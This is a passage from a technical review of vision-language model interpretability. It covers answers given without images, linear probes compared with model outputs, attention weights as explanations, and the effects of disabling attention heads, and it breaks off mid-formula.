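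Coarse detail, such as an object's outline, also matters. On questions where the right answer was "yes", the models said yes 93% to 99% of the time. With the object's pixels blacked out, they still said yes 67% to 94% of the time. The black shape kept the object's outline, and covering the whole box around the object, which hid the outline, lowered the range to 44% to 84%. Lan and colleagues then had an image generator replace the object with something unrelated. Six models still said yes to between 27% and 63% of these pictures, perhaps because the rest of the scene suggests the object, as a baseball field suggests a glove.

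A general tendency to answer yes could produce the same numbers. To check, Lan and colleagues calculated the margin log p(yes) − log p(no). It was strongly positive for the original pictures, close to zero without a picture, and in between when the object was blacked out or replaced. So the rest of the scene made the models favour yes, and removing the object weakened that preference even when the answer didn't change.

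Neither a language prior nor guessing can explain the models' scores of 94% to 98% on POPE as a whole. Without a picture, six of the seven models scored 50% or 51%, which is chance, and Gemma 3 12B scored 57%. Even when Lan and colleagues added "unknown" as an option, six of the seven never chose it without a picture.

### Answers about pictures that are not there

On other tests, models can infer much more from the text. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) call an answer a "mirage" if it describes, without any sign of doubt, a picture the model never received. They sent 200 questions such as "What is the license plate number shown?" with no picture attached. Models from OpenAI's GPT-5 family, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, among others, gave mirage answers more than 60% of the time on average. Gemini 3 Pro, for instance, gave a Texas plate number.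 The rate was lower in the companies' chat apps than through their APIs, but rose again when the prompt said there was an attachment. In *Detect Before You Leap*, Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026) found rates of 57.3% to 75.0% for 14 models on 19,004 samples.

A mirage answer can also be correct. Asadi and colleagues report that four closed models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy without pictures, on average over six benchmarks. This ratio includes lucky guesses. On MMMU-Pro, a test of college-level questions with four options each, GPT-5.1 got 47.9% right without pictures and 76.0% with them, a ratio of 63%. Random guessing would get 25% right, which would give a ratio of 25/76, or 33%. Counting only the accuracy above chance, GPT-5.1's ratio is (47.9 − 25)/(76.0 − 25), or 45%, which is still substantial.

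A model trained without images is a stronger control for the language prior. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on the questions and answers of a chest X-ray benchmark. On held-out questions, it outperformed every VLM they compared it with and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. A model can evidently infer many of the answers from the wording of those questions. Telling a model that the image is missing and asking it to guess is a weaker control, since GPT-5.1 did worse in most categories with that instruction than without it.

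*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) tests the newest closed models in this body of work. It put 4,751 questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and two models with public weights, with and without the pictures. At least one of the five was right without the picture on 46% of the questions. Asadi and colleagues propose discarding any question that a model answers correctly without the picture, but a model can do that by guessing. If five models guess at random on a yes/no question, at least one will be right 1 − 0.5⁵ = 96.9% of the time. The observed figure for yes/no questions was 86.2%. For multiple choice, it was 61.0%, compared with 69.9% for guessing. Both are below the guessing rate, so only the 17.5% for open questions is informative here.

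The benefit of including the picture also varied by question set, averaging 77 points of accuracy on questions about scanned documents but only one point on a set of expert medical questions. GPT-5.5 contributes little to these averages because it returned nothing for 79% of the questions asked without pictures. None of these studies covers the strongest models of late 2026.

Ahmed and colleagues also explain why training leaves room for such behaviour. Write A for the answer, Q for the question and V for the picture. The best possible model that ignores the picture has a higher training loss than the best model overall by exactly

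H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V) = I(A; V | Q)

Once the question is known, the picture may add little information about the answer. Suppose that 95% of the men in the training pictures wear hats and the rest wear glasses. A model that always predicts a 95% chance of "hat" then has an average loss of only 0.29 bits per question about what a man is wearing. If hats and glasses were equally common, always predicting 50% would give a loss of 1 bit. Training therefore does little to make the model use the picture.

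It is harder to establish whether a model also falls back on the text when it has the picture. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) label a response "mirage-like" if the model gives the same answer in similar words with and without the picture. The toy model with a weight of 3 would get this label for the man in the hat, although the picture strongly affects its answer. Linear probes on the hidden states predicted the label better than chance. Ben-Levi and colleagues hypothesise that some of these answers come from the text alone and others from a false image that the model constructs internally, but they call their evidence correlational.

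They also measure how much the question helps without the image, as log p(right answer | question) − log p(right answer | an empty prompt). For one small model this averaged 1.20 on MMMU-Pro, so the question alone made the right answer about 3.3 times as likely. On a radiology test it averaged −0.41, so the question alone didn't help.

### The image or the relation

If a model's accuracy drops sharply without the picture, the model needs something in it, but the drop doesn't show what. A model that only lists what is in the picture, such as a man, a woman, a hat and glasses, will do much worse with a blank picture, even though it has no information about who is wearing what. The five models that Frank and colleagues tested come close to this case. All five predicted words better with the image, but the same designs, retrained on the same captions, scored close to chance on the mirrored items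 of Nikolaus and colleagues. The tasks differ, but these models evidently used the image without being able to tell which person had the hat.

Noticing that a picture is blank requires even less. Ahmed and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on ordinary examples and on questions about blank pictures, which it had to decline to answer. Its mirage rate fell to zero on new blank pictures but was still about 92% when it received the wrong photograph.

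Removing a smaller part of the picture does not isolate the relation either. "Wearing" has no region of its own, so blacking out the hat removes the object along with the relation, and a model that only lists objects will react too. The hat and the glasses have to change places, as in the mirrored items, so that the right answer changes and an unchanged answer is an error. After a removal, an unchanged answer may still be right. In *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) made this kind of change to classic visual illusions. VLMs often answered correctly on the original and then gave the same answer to the altered version, although people could easily see the difference.

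## Comparing what a probe reads with what the model answers

A model that repeats its old answer about an altered illusion may have failed to encode the change, or may have encoded it and still answered wrongly. Answers alone cannot distinguish these cases. Several research groups have therefore trained probes on the same task they gave the model and compared the probes' scores with the model's. This method requires access to the model's hidden states but does not change them.

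### Names for the four outcomes

The probe can succeed or fail, and so can the model:

| | Model answers correctly | Model answers wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Probe recovers the concept | No sign of a problem | Cognitive failure |
| Probe does not recover it | Weak probe, or an answer from the text alone | Perceptual failure |

The names for the two failures come from *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026). *Seeing or Knowing?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction between "perception failure" and "utilization failure".

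The bottom row depends heavily on the probe. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) retrained each of its probes 1,000 times on shuffled answers to measure the scores produced by chance, and warns that a score near that level does not mean the information is absent. A later part of the model may also make up for a poor encoder. In *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* (2025), blocking attention in the last six layers of LLaVA 13B's vision encoder hardly affected how well the language model could identify parts of objects.

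### Driving scenes that differ in one detail

Theodoridis and colleagues used a driving simulator to make sets of images that are identical except for one concept. That concept is whether a pedestrian or traffic barrel is present, how many there are (from zero to four), whether a truck's left or right blinker is on, which side of the road a pedestrian walks on, or whether a pedestrian or bicycle faces left or right. Each class has 500 images at each distance, mostly from 5 to 50 metres. They trained the probes on images from some simulated towns and tested them on images from another, so memorising a street would not help.

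The five VLMs, one of them in two versions, all have fewer than four billion parameters. Theodoridis and colleagues trained linear probes on every layer of the vision encoder, on the projector's output and on every layer of the language model. To get one vector per layer of the encoder, they averaged over all the patches, which can erase a spatial relation. For example, if a patch has the value 1 for a lit blinker and 0 for an unlit one, a truck with its left blinker on gives (1, 0) and one with its right blinker on gives (0, 1). Both average to 0.5, so the two trucks look the same. They therefore also averaged the left and right parts of the image separately and kept both results.

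The difference was large. They corrected accuracy a for chance level c with the formula

a′ = (a − c)/(1 − c)

so that guessing scores 0 and perfection scores 1. With a single average, probes for the blinker stayed near 0 throughout the vision encoder. With two averages, they reached about 0.85 in Ovis2.5 and 0.73 in Qwen3-VL at 5 metres. In the middle layers of the language model, even the single-average probes jumped from roughly 0.1 to 0.9 within a layer or two. The encoder evidently keeps the blinkers' positions, from which the language model works out which one is on.

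The next table compares the models' answers with single-average probes on the encoder's last layer and with probes on the language model's last layer, all at 5 metres. Guessing gives 20% for counting and 50% for the other questions.

| Question | Model | Answer (%) | Encoder probe (%) | Last-layer probe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a barrel? | InternVL3.5 | 82.0 | 93.8 | 99.6 |
| How many barrels? | InternVL3.5 | 74.2 | 73.8 | 96.1 |
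| Which blinker is on? | InternVL3.5 | 50.0 | 53.9 | 99.9 |
| Which blinker is on? | Ovis2.5 | 100.0 | 57.7 | 100.0 |
| Which way is the pedestrian walking? | Ovis2.5 | 50.0 | 66.4 | 64.9 |
| Which way is the bicycle moving? | Ovis2.5 | 49.0 | 86.2 | 84.0 |

InternVL3.5 and the blinker make the clearest cognitive failure, and the walking pedestrian comes closest to a perceptual one.

These scores cover a whole test set, so they give only a range for the share of images in each cell. For InternVL3.5 and the number of barrels, the last-layer probe is right on 96.1% of images and the model is wrong on 25.8%. The probe is therefore right and the model wrong on at least 96.1 + 25.8 − 100 = 21.9% of images and at most 25.8%. For Ovis2.5 and the pedestrian, the same calculation gives a range of 14.9% to 50%, and many of the probe's correct readings there are due to chance.

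The design deals well with some common doubts about probes. The question is the same for every image in a set, so the text cannot reveal the answer. *Seen but Unsaid* (2026) cites evidence that a probe's success can overstate how far a model relies on what it sees if there is no test that removes the image. Probes trained on images from the simulator also detected pedestrians in real street photographs, with 81.5% to 97.6% accuracy.

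### The probe's head start

Even with these checks, the probe has an advantage over the model because it was trained on 400 labelled images per class from the same task at the same distance, while the model was given one question.

The comparison at the last layer makes it easy to work out what this advantage amounts to. Let h be the final hidden state at the last token. The model multiplies h by a matrix with one row for each word in its vocabulary, so it prefers "left" to "right" if

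(w_left − w_right) · h > 0

The probe says "left" if

a · h + b > 0

Both are linear tests of the same vector. But the model's rows have to work for every text in which "left" or "right" might come next, whereas the experimenters fitted a and b to this truck. In the smaller models, h has 2,048 numbers and the training set for the blinker has about 800 images, so a probe could fit almost any labelling of those images. Only the probe's accuracy in the unseen town shows that it generalises beyond them.

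A gap between the two scores can therefore arise in different ways. The concept may lie in a direction that does not affect the model's test, in which case the model does not use it at this point. Or the model's test may depend on the concept but have its threshold in the wrong place. Suppose the left-hand side of the model's test is 3 when the left blinker is on and 1 when the right one is on. The model answers "left" every time and scores 50%, while a probe with a threshold of 2 scores 100%. Yet the model's probability of "left" (taking only the two answers) falls from 0.95 with the left blinker on to 0.73 with the right one on, so the model does use the information, but too weakly to change its answer.

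InternVL3.5 scored exactly 50.0% on the blinker, the score a model would get by always naming the same side. This fits either explanation. Measuring how far its probabilities move between the two images would help decide between them, as it did for the yes bias that Abtahi and Maksud found in a larger InternVL model.

Some evidence suggests that the models' outputs contain information that their answers don't. Theodoridis and colleagues trained a sparse classifier on the scores the models give to all the words in their vocabulary. In some cases it nearly closed the gap by relying on variants of the right answer, such as "tw" for "two". In those cases the image did affect the output, but partly through words the accuracy score doesn't count. In other cases the classifier found no useful words, or only ones unrelated to the question.

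The answers also depend on the prompt. When the prompt listed the options, Ovis2.5 and Qwen3-VL identified the blinker every time. When it didn't, and the answer was taken to be the option with the higher probability, they scored 50% and 52%. So a "cognitive failure" may appear only when the question is asked a certain way.

### One line and eleven dots

In *Vision-Language Models Reproduce a Human Mental Extrapolation Bias in the Watanabe Illusion* (Watanabe, Ueda and colleagues, 2026), the probe and the model were given different images. The illusion shows a short sloping line inside a circle on the left and a column of 11 dots on the right. If extended, the line would hit the top dot, but people tend to say it hits one nearer the middle. The 131 participants' average answer was dot 4.65 counting from the top and, in a separate question, dot 6.36 counting from the bottom.

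Qwen2.5-VL-32B's answers averaged 5.22 from the top and 5.40 from the bottom. The correct answers are 1 and 11, so its errors were 4.22 and 5.60 dots. Linear probes on the vision encoder recovered the angle of the line with an R² of 0.985 (1 would be perfect) and an average error of 2.23 degrees. R² was still 0.981 at the point where the visual features enter the language model. In the comparison, the probe's error in locating the dot that the line would hit was 0.71 dots, about a sixth to an eighth of the model's. Watanabe and colleagues conclude that the bias most likely arises in the language model.

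The ratio is less informative than it looks because the probe's error is an average over 68 generated images (17 angles in four versions each), whereas the model's errors come from repeated questions about a single image. The researchers also tested the probe by leaving out one image at a time, so its training data usually included the other three versions of the same angle. Leaving out all four versions of an angle would be a harder test.

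The model was shown only one image, in which the correct dot is at the end of the column. Guessing among the 11 dots would give an average error of 5, and always answering "the fifth" would give errors of 4 and 6, close to what the model produced. A consistent observer's two answers, one counted from the top and one from the bottom, should add up to 12. Qwen's add up to 10.62. Claude Sonnet 4.6 is further off, with 4.30 from the top and 3.97 from the bottom, which are quite different dots. Part of what looks like a human illusion could therefore be a preference for middling numbers. Asking the model about all 68 images would show whether its answers change with the angle of the line at all. Watanabe and colleagues acknowledge the reliance on one image and suggest using lines that point to the middle of the column.

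They also used the logit lens, which, unlike a probe, is not trained on labelled examples. It applies the model's own output matrix to the hidden states of earlier layers, which gives the word that each layer would produce if it were the last. After the words "The line would hit the", the correct digit, "1", was the most likely next word in layers 35 to 45 of 64, with a probability of up to about 0.5. By the last layer, its probability had fallen to 0.04, and "5" was the most likely at 0.29. This is better evidence than the probes provide that the right answer appears inside the model and then becomes less likely than a wrong one. But "1" was the right answer in every run, so the middle layers might favour "1" whatever the line does. Testing an image with a different right answer would settle this.

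### Where the information goes missing

A probe on the vision encoder cannot show whether the language model ever receives the information in a form that it can read. Probing several stages narrows this down. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) did so for everyday photographs from a collection called Pascal VOC:

| Model | Encoder probe (%) | Projector probe (%) | Response probe (%) | Text answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
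| BLIP-2 | 98.0 | 99.0 | 57.6 | 38.0 |
| InstructBLIP | 98.0 | 98.6 | 95.0 | 70.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 96.8 | 95.8 | 91.0 | 90.2 |

In BLIP-2, most of the information loss occurs before the response stage, so the final step has much less to work with. InstructBLIP still has the information at that stage, but its answers don't reflect it. If we compared only the encoder probe with the text answer, both models would appear to have the information and not use it.

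In *Hidden in plain sight*, Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) compared VLMs with their own vision encoders on six visual tasks, including judging depth and finding matching points in two images. The VLMs often scored near chance where a direct read-out of the encoder did well. The read-out for matching points needs no trained classifier, because a program can choose the candidate whose feature vector is most similar to that of the reference point. This gives the read-out much less of an advantage over the VLM than training a classifier would, although someone still has to choose similarity as the criterion.

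To find the cause, Fu and colleagues probed every layer of the VLMs. The probes did about as well as on the vision model alone, so the information does not seem to fade on its way through. The VLMs' multiple-choice answers also resembled those they gave without an image, which suggests that they were relying on language priors. *Believing Is Seeing* (2026) lists several other studies in which a model still encoded or attended to visual evidence when it answered from prior knowledge.

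### Animals with the wrong number of legs

Li, Li and colleagues avoided labelled examples in a different way. They showed three small VLMs pictures of animals edited to have an unusual number of legs. The models almost never answered questions about these pictures correctly. The researchers then trained a separate network to redraw each picture from the hidden states at the image tokens after the last layer. This network learned only from ordinary photographs, so it had no examples of extra legs and no training in counting. Two people looked at the redrawn animals and found the unusual number of legs in 93.4% of cases for one model and 97.8% for the other two.

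The decoder is unlikely to have learned or made up the unusual number, since its training would have pushed it towards the normal one. The result shows that the detail was recoverable, which is all that encoding requires here. But people did the counting, and a redrawn picture of a five-legged dog contains the number five only in the way the original does. The VLM may have no state that separates "five" from "four" in a way its later steps can read.

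The decoder redrew the picture from the last layer's states at the image tokens. Those states could not have affected the answer, which comes from the last text token, but the information must have been present in earlier layers for the decoder to recover it.

For the second part of the study, Li, Li and colleagues built 3,049 examples in which the image conflicts with general knowledge, such as the Eiffel Tower in a desert. They asked six models each question twice, once with the instruction to consider only the image and once with the instruction to ignore it. A model passes a pair if it gives the right answer the higher probability both times. On average, the models passed 14.7% of the pairs, below the 25% expected from choosing at random. They favoured the right answer 45.7% of the time when told to consider only the image and 68.9% of the time when told to ignore it. If these successes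 were independent, the models would pass about 0.457 × 0.689 = 31% of pairs. The actual rate is much lower, which suggests that they usually kept the same answer whatever the instruction.

To test whether this was a general problem with following instructions, Li, Li and colleagues replaced each image with a sentence describing the same odd fact. The models then followed the evidence 73.9% of the time. When told to ignore it, they did so 69.5% of the time, almost the same as with images. The weakness is therefore mostly in following images. However, the sentence also makes the task easier, because it states what the model would have to work out from the image.

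### Giving the model the same training

The comparison is fairest when both read-outs get the same examples. Fu and colleagues partly did this by training one, five or ten extra vectors at the start of the prompt without changing the model. This helped a little, but the gains soon levelled off and the models still scored below the direct read-out, so poor prompt wording was not the main problem. They then fine-tuned the vision encoder, the projector and the language model separately. Training the language model helped most, which fits their view that the language model is the bottleneck.

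In *Anchored, Not Graded* (2026), VLMs had trouble judging the slant and curvature of textured surfaces, but did reasonably well after training on the task. Probes on the visual features from before this training suggested that the errors came from the language read-out, not the vision encoder.

If training closes the gap, the features must contain enough information for the model to learn the task. But the untrained model may have been unable to use that information, and training may have taught it how. Training can also improve performance in different ways. *VLMs Need Words* (2026) compares two methods of making models better at matching shapes and image regions. Teaching them arbitrary names strengthens a shortcut through language, while training them directly on matching improves the visual comparison itself.

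Theodoridis and colleagues' results allow this comparison, although the study was not designed for it. They tested two versions of one model, one with only supervised fine-tuning and one with reinforcement learning added. The version with reinforcement learning identified the blinker 81% of the time, against 58% for the other, while the last-layer probe scored nearly the same on both (99.7% and 98.1%). The extra training evidently improved how the model turned the information into an answer, but had little effect on whether a probe could find it.

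Transfer to new kinds of question is a stricter test, because the model has had no labelled examples of the new task. Li, Li and colleagues fine-tuned their six models only on conflicts of place and time, such as the Eiffel Tower in the desert. The average pass rate across all categories rose from 14.7% to 52.7%, and reached nearly 80% for colour, which the training had not covered. The models could apparently already read colours from the image and only needed to learn when to rely on them. Counting improved much less, even though the redrawn animals had almost always kept their extra legs. Learning to rely on the image is therefore probably not enough for the models to count correctly.

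## Attention weights as explanations, and the effect of disabling heads

Comparing a probe's result with a model's answer cannot show which part of the model produces the answer. Attention weights seem to offer more direct evidence, because the model uses them to compute its output. In 2019, researchers disagreed about whether attention weights explain the output of text-only models, and the same question now arises for VLMs.

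### One prediction, many attention patterns

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of how much each word matters, and very different weights should give a different prediction. They tested this mainly on recurrent networks, which read a text word by word in both directions and then apply a single attention step. For a yes/no task, such a network computes

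ŷ = σ(θ · Σ_t α_t h_t)

where h_t is the hidden state at word t, α_t is the attention weight on it and θ is a vector learned in training.

One of Jain and Wallace's examples is a negative film review. The network attends strongly to "waste" and gives the review a 0.01 probability of being positive. Jain and Wallace found other weights, mainly on "was", that also gave 0.01. Randomly shuffling the original weights changed the output by a median of only 0.006. They argued that "waste" and "was" cannot both be responsible for the prediction, so a heat map that highlights either word is misleading.

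The formula suggests how this can happen. Because the network reads in both directions, the hidden state at "was" can carry information about "waste". If θ · h_t is −4.6 at both words, any division of the weight between them gives σ(−4.6) = 0.01. The weights show which hidden states the network draws on, but not which words the information came from. VLMs have the same problem with images, since the vision encoder mixes information between patches.

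The correlations fit this explanation. Jain and Wallace ranked words by attention and by how sensitive the output was to each word, and compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The average τ ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 across datasets for recurrent networks, and from 0.48 to 0.84 for a simpler network that processes each word separately.

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted the weak correlations but rejected the argument from alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had computed new weights for each text separately, bypassing the part of the network that normally produces them, so they had not shown that any trained model would attend this way. Wiegreffe and Pinter also held that attention offers one possible explanation, not the only one. The film reviews in the data average 179 words and the output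 is a single number, so it is unsurprising that many sets of weights give the same result.

They proposed four tests:

- Train the network with equal weights on all words, to see whether it needs attention at all.
- Train it several times from different random starting points, to see how much the weights vary anyway.
- Give the weights to a simpler model that sees each word on its own, and check whether they help it.
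- Train a complete network to make the same predictions with different attention.

With equal weights, the score for sorting news articles by topic fell only from 0.964 to 0.960, so attention could hardly explain much there. For detecting diabetes in hospital notes it fell from 0.775 to 0.706. (These are F1 scores, which combine the share of true cases found with the share of reported cases that are true.) The test with the simpler model gave these F1 scores:

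| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Single sentences from reviews | Whole film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simpler model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Network trained to attend differently | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

In a simpler model, the original attention weights beat equal weights on every task and clearly beat the alternative weights on three of the four. The original weights therefore encode which words are informative. But the simpler model is a new one, so its success does not show how the original network makes its predictions.

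The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Jain and Wallace showed that a model can make the same prediction under two different attention patterns. The prediction could still change under a third pattern, such as one that ignores both "waste" and "was".

### Removing heads from text models

Researchers can also remove some of a transformer's heads and measure how much performance drops. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) did this to trained models without retraining them. They could remove about 20% of the heads from a translation model and 40% from BERT with no noticeable drop, and some layers needed only one head.

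Voita and colleagues, who had defined syntactic heads in translation models, continued to train such a model with a penalty for keeping heads active. Shutting down 38 of its 48 encoder heads lowered its score by only 0.15 points on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with human translations. Specialised heads, including the syntactic ones, were those the model shut down last.

This suggests that syntactic heads do something useful and hard to replace. However, the remaining heads could adapt as training continued, so the result shows which heads a model can learn to do without. Removing heads from a finished model, as Michel and colleagues did, comes closer to testing what that model uses.

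### Sharp attention and correct answers

Users of VLMs often take a heat map with one bright spot as a sign that the answer is reliable. In *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models*, Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026) tested this on LLaVA-1.5-7B, PaliGemma-3B and Qwen2-VL-7B. They averaged attention to the image over heads and answer tokens, then measured how many separate clusters it formed and how evenly it was spread (its entropy). Over 3,090 examples, neither measure's correlation with correctness was distinguishable from zero (0.001 for the number of clusters and −0.012 for entropy).

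But masking the 30% of patches with the most attention reduced accuracy by 8.2 points for LLaVA and 11.3 for PaliGemma. These results are compatible, because the correlation is calculated across different questions, while masking measures the change in accuracy on the same questions. Suppose a model attends sharply on 100 questions and diffusely on another 100, and gets 70 right in each group. The correlation between sharpness and correctness is zero. If masking the most attended patches reduces both groups to 60 correct answers, accuracy falls by ten points and the correlation is still zero. In this example, the model uses information from those patches, but diffuse attention does not explain its errors.

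Sharpness also doesn't measure where the attention goes, and even well-placed attention may not help. When asked "Is the dog wearing a collar?", PaliGemma attended to a single compact area and answered "no", although the dog had a collar and earlier layers had favoured "yes".

Attention did carry some information about whether LLaVA's answers were correct. A classifier trained on attention features from all 32 layers reached an AUROC of 0.725, meaning that it gave a randomly chosen correct answer a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one 72.5% of the time. A probe on a single hidden state reached 0.956 on POPE, the test of whether an object is in a photograph.

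The masking result needs a comparison with random patches, since hiding 30% of a picture will hurt performance somewhat whichever patches are hidden. *AnswerMap* (2026) made this comparison in Qwen3-VL-4B with a smaller area, 12.5% of the picture. On TextVQA, which asks about writing in photographs, deleting the region with the most attention changed 18.8% of correct answers, against 8.2% for random regions. On GQA, which asks about everyday scenes, the figures were 3.0% and 4.5%, so the attended region mattered no more than a random one.

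On GQA, the answers did depend on regions of the picture that the attention map did not identify. *AnswerMap* also tested a map that does not use attention. This map is made by showing the model one strip of the picture at a time, asking whether the strip contains what the question is about, and combining the model's answers for rows and columns. Deleting the regions ranked highest on this map changed 22.4% of correct answers.

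### Attention to the right evidence

Different heads attend to different things, so averaging them can hide the few that locate the relevant object. Kang and colleagues chose their three localization heads partly by low spatial entropy, which is close to the sharpness that Mann and colleagues found uninformative. In every model, the heads that most often had low entropy also tended to match the described object better, with a rank correlation above 0.7. So sharpness can help identify a head that locates objects, even if it does not predict whether the model's answer is right. In the weakest of Kang and colleagues' ten models, three heads located the object in 73.2% of cases on one standard test.

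Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, report that VLMs often attended to the right region of an image even when they gave the wrong answer. They found that shallow layers attend mostly to text, while deeper layers attend to small regions that contain the evidence. They then used this attention to mask the image so that the evidence stood out, which improved accuracy in LLaVA, Qwen, Gemma and InternVL models without any training.

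They conclude that the models encode reliable evidence but underuse it. The improvement shows that the attention pointed to something useful. But masking also makes the picture easier, so the model may not have extracted the right answer from that region the first time.

Wang, Wu and Wang (2026), in *Look at Where You Think*, used artificial scenes in which one small object decides the answer. Removing all image tokens outside the box around that object raised Qwen2.5-VL-3B's accuracy by 16.8 points. Giving the model the full picture plus a second copy of the tokens in the box changed accuracy by only 1.8 points. In these scenes, removing distractions helped the model more than repeating the relevant evidence.

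Wang and colleagues also measured how much attention falls inside the evidence box, using heads selected for finding objects. They tested six VLMs that answer without first writing out their reasoning, in 12 combinations of model and dataset. Attention to the evidence was higher for correct answers in all 12, and the difference was statistically clear in nine. For Qwen2.5-VL-3B, on 166 questions about small details in large photographs, five heads put 22.1% of their visual attention in the box when the answer was right and 11.0% when it was wrong. Accuracy was 63.4% in the quarter of questions with the least attention to the evidence and 90.7% in the quarter with the most.

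This qualifies the result of Mann and colleagues by showing that attention does differ between right and wrong answers if researchers look at the right heads and at where those heads attend. But the correlation is weak, at 0.24, so attention to the evidence accounts for about 6% of the variation in correctness. Mann and colleagues also selected heads, by their direct effect on the output, and their attention features accounted for at most 8%, so the studies differ less than correlations of 0.001 and 0.24 suggest.

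The result also fits Liu and colleagues' finding. On average, the evidence box covers 0.83% of the image tokens. Even when the answer is wrong, the heads give the box about 13 times as much attention as they would if they attended evenly (11.0/0.83). The model can therefore attend strongly to the right evidence and still answer incorrectly, although it attends to that evidence even more when it answers correctly.

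Part of the difference could come from the questions. A larger object fills a larger box, which receives more attention, and the object is also easier to see. For another model, Qwen3.5-4B, Wang and colleagues corrected for this by dividing the attention in the box by the box's share of the image tokens. Before any reasoning, the heads attended to the evidence more than uniform attention would in 80% of the questions that the model later answered correctly and 55% of those it got wrong. Box size alone therefore does not explain the difference, but other features that make a question easy still could.

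Testing whether attention affects the answer requires changing the attention. Wang and colleagues first made four of Qwen3.5-4B's heads attend more to the image as a whole, and accuracy barely changed (74.2%, against 74.1% before). They then trained the model to direct certain heads towards the evidence whenever its written reasoning stated a fact about an object. After further training on final answers, it scored 1.8 points higher than a model that had the same training without the attention target (95% interval 0.5 to 2.9). Where the heads attend seems to matter more than how much they attend to the image overall, although training may also have changed what the heads pass on.

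At the words that state a visual fact, Qwen3.5-4B's selected heads attended much more to the evidence than to an equally large piece of background. At the final answer, they attended to both equally, because the model had already written down the facts it needed. For a model that reasons in text, a heat map taken at the answer can therefore miss the step at which the model took information from the picture.

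### Switching off heads in vision-language models

If a head's attention shows where the model gets its evidence, switching the head off should make the model worse at finding that evidence. Switching off any head can do damage, so the drop in performance supports this explanation only if it is larger than the drop from switching off other heads.

*Retrieval Heads Meet Vision* ranked heads by how much they attend to the described object while the model writes its answer. In eleven VLMs, masking the top 20 heads, about 2% of the total, reduced box-drawing accuracy by up to 80 points, while masking 20 random heads had little effect. Masking the heads identified by Kang and colleagues' method reduced accuracy by less than masking the top 20 did. The misplaced boxes usually still had valid coordinates, so the models had not simply stopped working.

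The effect extended to questions that required no box, including those about attributes, counting and spatial relations. LLaVA-NeXT's accuracy in drawing boxes also fell from 85.8% to 5.8% when the experimenters masked the heads identified in another VLM, which has the same type of language model but a different vision encoder.

Ranking heads by attention from the answer was better at identifying important heads than ranking them by attention from the prompt. Li and colleagues scored VisualBERT's heads by attention from the caption's words, which is closer to the prompt method. VisualBERT has a different design, so this is only a reason for caution about conclusions drawn from its heads.

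Wang and colleagues used a stricter control. They took the four heads of Qwen3.5-4B that best located objects on separate training questions and compared them with four random heads from the same layers. They repeated the comparison with eight heads in a test where the model had to choose an answer without reasoning.

In Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026), *Process then Retrieve*, the selected heads are those with the most attention to the image as a whole, whatever part they attend to. The model is PaliGemma-3B, and another VLM judged its output. The following table compares some of the results:

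| Study | Heads off | Task | All heads on (%) | Random heads off (%) | Selected heads off (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision* | 20 | Spatial questions, Qwen3-VL-8B | 78.2 | 76.4 | 36.9 |
| *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision* | 20 | Mathematics with pictures, Qwen3-VL-8B | 66.5 | 69.4 | 43.0 |
| Wang and colleagues | 4 | Details in large photographs, Qwen3.5-4B | 74.1 | 73.5 | 60.3 |
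| Wang and colleagues | 8 | Forced choice without reasoning, Qwen3.5-4B | 52.6 | 52.6 | 36.8 |
| Shanbhag and colleagues | 20 | Captions, PaliGemma-3B | 83 | – | 66 |
| Shanbhag and colleagues | 20 | Questions, PaliGemma-3B | 68 | – | 68 |

The PaliGemma results are the hardest to interpret. With five or ten heads disabled, accuracy on questions rose four points to 72%, but this could easily be chance because the experiments used only 100 to 200 samples. The fall in caption quality is too large to dismiss as chance. But without figures for disabling random heads, it does not show that heads with a lot of attention to the image matter more than others. Such heads may also attend to parts of the image irrelevant to the question.

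*Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* selected heads by their effect on the model's answer rather than by their attention patterns. It gave the model a picture with the object removed, copied in one head's output from the original picture, and measured how much this restored the right answer. It then zeroed the highest-ranked heads and, as a control, the same number of low-ranked heads. This control is more lenient than zeroing random heads, because the low-ranked heads had already shown almost no effect.

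The same study found that zeroing the heads important for naming an object greatly reduced localization accuracy, even though these heads only partly overlap with those important for locating it. The paper's interpretation is that the model first identifies the object and then works out its extent. A head can therefore be necessary for locating an object without doing the locating itself.

Researchers can also use probes to choose which heads to disable. Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Functional Roles of Attention Heads in Vision Language Models*, trained a classifier on each head's output to identify the kind of step a question required, such as recognising an object or doing arithmetic. In six VLMs, suppressing the 10% of heads with the most accurate classifiers generally harmed performance much more than suppressing the same number of random heads. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B,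 accuracy on arithmetic fell to zero. A head whose output reveals that a question involves arithmetic does not necessarily do the arithmetic. But suppressing the heads chosen for one kind of step harmed that step more than suppressing those chosen for another, which suggests that the damage was at least partly specific.

### What switching off a head can hide

A head can contribute to an answer without being necessary, because another head may do the same job. Suppose two heads each pass on the value 1 when the man has the hat and 0 when he does not. Call these values u and v, and let a later layer compute

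min(1, u + v)

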